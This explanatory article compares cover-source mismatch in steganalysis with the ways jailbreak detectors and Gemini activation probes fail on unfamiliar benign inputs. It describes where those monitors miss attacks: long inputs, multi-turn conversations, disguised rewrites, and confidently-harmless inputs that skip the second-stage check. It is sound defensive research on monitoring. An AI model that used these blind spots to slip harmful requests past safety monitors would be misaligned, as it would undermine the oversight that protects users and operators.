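| Binghamton University | 25.2% | 0.145 | 0.71% |
| Shenzhen University | 51.6% | 0.252 | 5.86% |

The Binghamton team, which included Jessica Fridrich and Jan Butora, trained a separate detector for each JPEG quality. Despite the team's result, the organisers concluded that robust steganalysis still needed much more work, because performance varied across image types.

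After a second ALASKA contest, it seemed possible that neural networks had largely solved the problem. Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* by changing one image property at a time. In one experiment, they used photographs from one camera at one sensitivity setting and processed the same scenes in different ways. They hid messages with J-UNIWARD at 0.3 bits per DCT coefficient and trained a network on each version, plus one on an equal mixture of all versions. The next table gives P_E as a percentage, calculated from their results for a Canon camera.

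| Processing of the test images | Trained on the same processing | Trained on the worst other processing | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMaZE colour reconstruction | 16.8% | 50.0% | 22.8% |
| Bilinear colour reconstruction | 0.1% | 47.4% | 0.1% |
| PPG colour reconstruction | 1.5% | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Mild sharpening | 36.0% | 49.9% | 36.4% |
| Mild noise removal | 2.3% | 48.2% | 6.8% |
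| Strong noise removal | 0.1% | 48.0% | 0.4% |

The first three rows differ mainly in how the software fills in missing colours. The middle column leaves out a network trained on strongly sharpened images, which failed to learn even its own source. P_E already uses the best threshold for each test set, so adjusting the threshold could not lower the errors near 50 per cent.

Changing the camera also affected the error, and the effect depended on which camera the network was trained on. A network trained on images from a Nikon had an error of 1.6 per cent on that camera and 44.3 per cent on a Canon. A network trained on the Canon had an error of 14.6 per cent on the Nikon. Picture content had a smaller effect. Training on smooth scenes and testing on textured ones, with the same camera and processing, added at most 12.5 percentage points to the error.

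### Mixing, matching and imitating sources

The mixed training set worked well, although it was no larger than the others. In earlier experiments with rich models, Giboulot and colleagues had needed many more examples to get this benefit. However, the mixture contained every kind of processing in the test, whereas an image from the internet may have gone through a combination of processing that no training set includes.

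Adding more sources to the training data does not always help. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some mixtures were ineffective and a small, carefully chosen one did better on images from real use. The alternative is to identify the source of a suspect image and use a detector trained on similar images. This fails if no available training set is similar enough, and even a slight error in the JPEG quality can greatly reduce accuracy.

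Abecidan and colleagues create a suitable training set instead of choosing one. Their method, TADA, takes raw photographs and learns a filter that makes their noise resemble the noise in the suspect images. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum. The pixel itself has weight a, each neighbour at its sides has weight c, and each neighbour at its corners has weight b, where

a + 4(b + c) = 1.

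With b = 0, the filter blurs the image when a = 0.6 and c = 0.1, and sharpens it when a = 1.4 and c = −0.1. Both settings leave flat areas unchanged because the weights add up to one. The steganalyst compresses the filtered photographs with the suspect images' JPEG settings, embeds messages in copies of the compressed photographs, and trains a detector on both sets.

TADA does not require labels showing which suspect images hold messages, because it compares noise properties that processing changes much more than embedding does. It substantially reduced the loss from mismatch using 500 unlabelled images from the suspect source. But the method assumes that all suspect images went through the same processing, and that the steganalyst knows the embedding algorithm and payload.

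A steganalysis detector may face unfamiliar cover images, unfamiliar embedding algorithms, or both. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), a benchmark, tests the two kinds of mismatch separately, with known algorithms on new cover images and with algorithms absent from the detector's training data. Studies of jailbreak detectors often test new attacks but use benign inputs much like those in the training data, so they can overlook errors caused by unfamiliar benign inputs.

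### When a detector treats unfamiliar inputs as malicious

JailDAM, a jailbreak detector from 2025, shows how much the choice of benign inputs can matter. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The designers trained the autoencoder on benign data, so it should reconstruct benign inputs well and malicious ones badly. JailDAM therefore treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack.

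Hua and colleagues repeated JailDAM's original test and then added benign datasets from other fields, including questions about medical images.

| Benign test inputs | AUROC | Precision | Attacks caught (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 0.913 | 0.949 | 97.6% |
| Including unfamiliar datasets | 0.706 | 0.569 | 94.5% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell sharply while recall barely changed, so most of the added errors were false alarms. If half of the inputs in each test were malicious, these figures would mean that the false-alarm rate rose from about 5 to 72 per cent.

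An autoencoder trained only on benign inputs measures how unfamiliar an input is. A chest X-ray with a harmless question may be as unfamiliar as a jailbreak. To distinguish them, the detector also needs to know what attacks look like. Hua and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on malicious inputs and subtracted its error from that of the first. The errors in this example are invented:

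| Input | Error of benign autoencoder | Error of malicious autoencoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Jailbreak | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The difference between the two errors can separate the X-ray from the jailbreak, which the first error alone cannot do. Representational Contrastive Scoring applies the same principle to the protected model's activations.

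On Hua and colleagues' mixed benchmark, adding the second autoencoder raised the share of attacks caught from 70.6 to 93.4 per cent. The false-alarm rate fell only from 27.1 to 24.4 per cent, so at the chosen thresholds the main benefit was catching more attacks. The method also depends on the malicious examples, because a new attack that resembles neither them nor the benign examples may, like the X-ray, have a difference near zero.

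### How many alarms are real

A false-alarm rate of 24 per cent would be unacceptable in a public service, and even much lower rates cause trouble when attacks are rare. Hua and colleagues' best detector on LLaVA, MCD at layer 16, caught 97.2 per cent of malicious inputs and flagged 15.2 per cent of benign ones. Suppose that a service receives a million inputs and that one in 1,000 is an attack:

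- Of the 1,000 attacks, the detector catches 972.
- Of the 999,000 benign inputs, it flags about 151,850.

Only 972 of about 152,820 alarms (0.6 per cent) are real. In a balanced test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the same detector would produce 972 real alarms and 152 false ones, a precision of 86 per cent.

Hua and colleagues note that an operator can set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent, and they expect the detector to still catch most attacks because its AUROC is high. They don't report the detection rate at that threshold, but we can estimate it by assuming that benign and malicious scores follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, MCD's AUROC of 0.986 implies that the average benign and malicious scores are 3.1 standard deviations apart.

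| False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.2% (measured) | 97.2% (measured) | 972 | 151,850 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 78% (estimated) | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 51% (estimated) | 510 | 999 | 34% |

Even if the detector still caught 97.2 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be for real attacks. The operator can increase that share by raising the threshold further, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

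The same arithmetic applies to steganalysis. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, about 62 per cent of the alarms from the ALASKA winners' detector would be real if one image in ten held a message, but 1.5 per cent would be if one in 1,000 did. Giboulot and colleagues argue that a steganalyst can accept missed messages, but that a false alarm has serious consequences.

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares one malicious input with one benign input at a time, so it stays the same whether attacks make up half of the traffic or a millionth of it. Precision depends on how common attacks are, but precision measured on a balanced test set is the value for a service where half the requests are attacks.

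Small test sets also make low false-alarm rates hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, a test with 1,000 benign inputs has a 37 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. An operator can instead estimate the rate from its own traffic without labelling it. When one request in 1,000 is an attack, the share of requests that the monitor flags can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The flagged share gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for the inputs that users actually send, including unfamiliar ones.

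### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind ran into both problems while building activation monitors for its language model Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers called probes on the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect text requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs but also tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

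The table compares several probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to classify the requests.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long benign inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 7.6% |
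| Rolling-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

The linear probe failed on long inputs because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose that 200 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 0.2 in an input of 1,000 tokens but about −0.999 in one of 900,000, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless input. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary tokens can still outweigh the important ones.

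MultiMax instead takes the highest token score from each of several learned scoring functions, called heads, and adds these scores. Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but each additional token is another chance for a high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, an input of 1,000 tokens would cause one about 0.1 per cent of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens about 59 per cent of the time.

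The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest, so a short harmful passage can stand out but a single odd token has less influence. Training an attention probe directly on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

A better design fixed the failure on long inputs, but the selected rolling-window probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, despite training on such conversations. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise them. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data, and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

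Because attacks are rare, they also gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary requests ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate when setting thresholds. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, this weighting treats one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms. False alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity had much less weight. The selected probe flagged 6.7 per cent of the short cybersecurity questions, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary requests.

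To reduce the remaining errors, Kramár and colleagues paired the probe with a larger model. They use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the cases in between. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has used these findings in the probes that now protect public versions of Gemini.

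The second model also needs testing on unfamiliar inputs. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55 per cent of the long attacks. As in Anthropic's two-stage system, inputs that the probe confidently rates as harmless never reach the larger model. These may include unfamiliar kinds of attack.

### More features also detect more harmless differences

Steganalysts adopted rich models because many small differences together can reveal a message that no single feature reveals. Small differences between harmless sources add up in the same way. Suppose a detector measures how far an input lies from the benign average, using d independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its threshold flags 1 per cent of familiar benign inputs. Suppose also that benign inputs from a new source differ from familiar ones by 0.3 standard deviations on every feature, and that attacks differ by 0.5.

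| Features | Familiar benign inputs flagged | Unfamiliar benign inputs flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% | 2% |
| 256 | 1% | 10% | 61% |
| 4,096 | 1% | 94% | Almost 100% |

With one feature, the detector raises few false alarms but catches few attacks. With 4,096, it catches nearly every attack but also flags nearly every input from the new source. A test that used only familiar benign inputs would show the improvement in the last column but a constant false-alarm rate.

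A detector trained on both benign inputs and attacks can do better if the new benign source and the attacks differ from familiar inputs in different directions. It can ignore a harmless difference only if its training data include examples of that difference or the difference happens not to affect the score. Each added layer or type of measurement may respond to new properties of harmless inputs, such as their language, length or image style, so a richer monitor also needs more varied benign training data.

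Giboulot and colleagues' tables suggest a way to check whether that range is wide enough. A developer can leave one type of benign input, such as medical images or long documents, out of training, measure the false-alarm rate on it, and repeat this for every other type. The developer should report each type's rate separately. If a monitor flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary requests and 30 per cent of medical images, and medical images make up one request in 1,000, its overall false-alarm rate is only about 0.13 per cent, but a radiologist would find the service nearly unusable.
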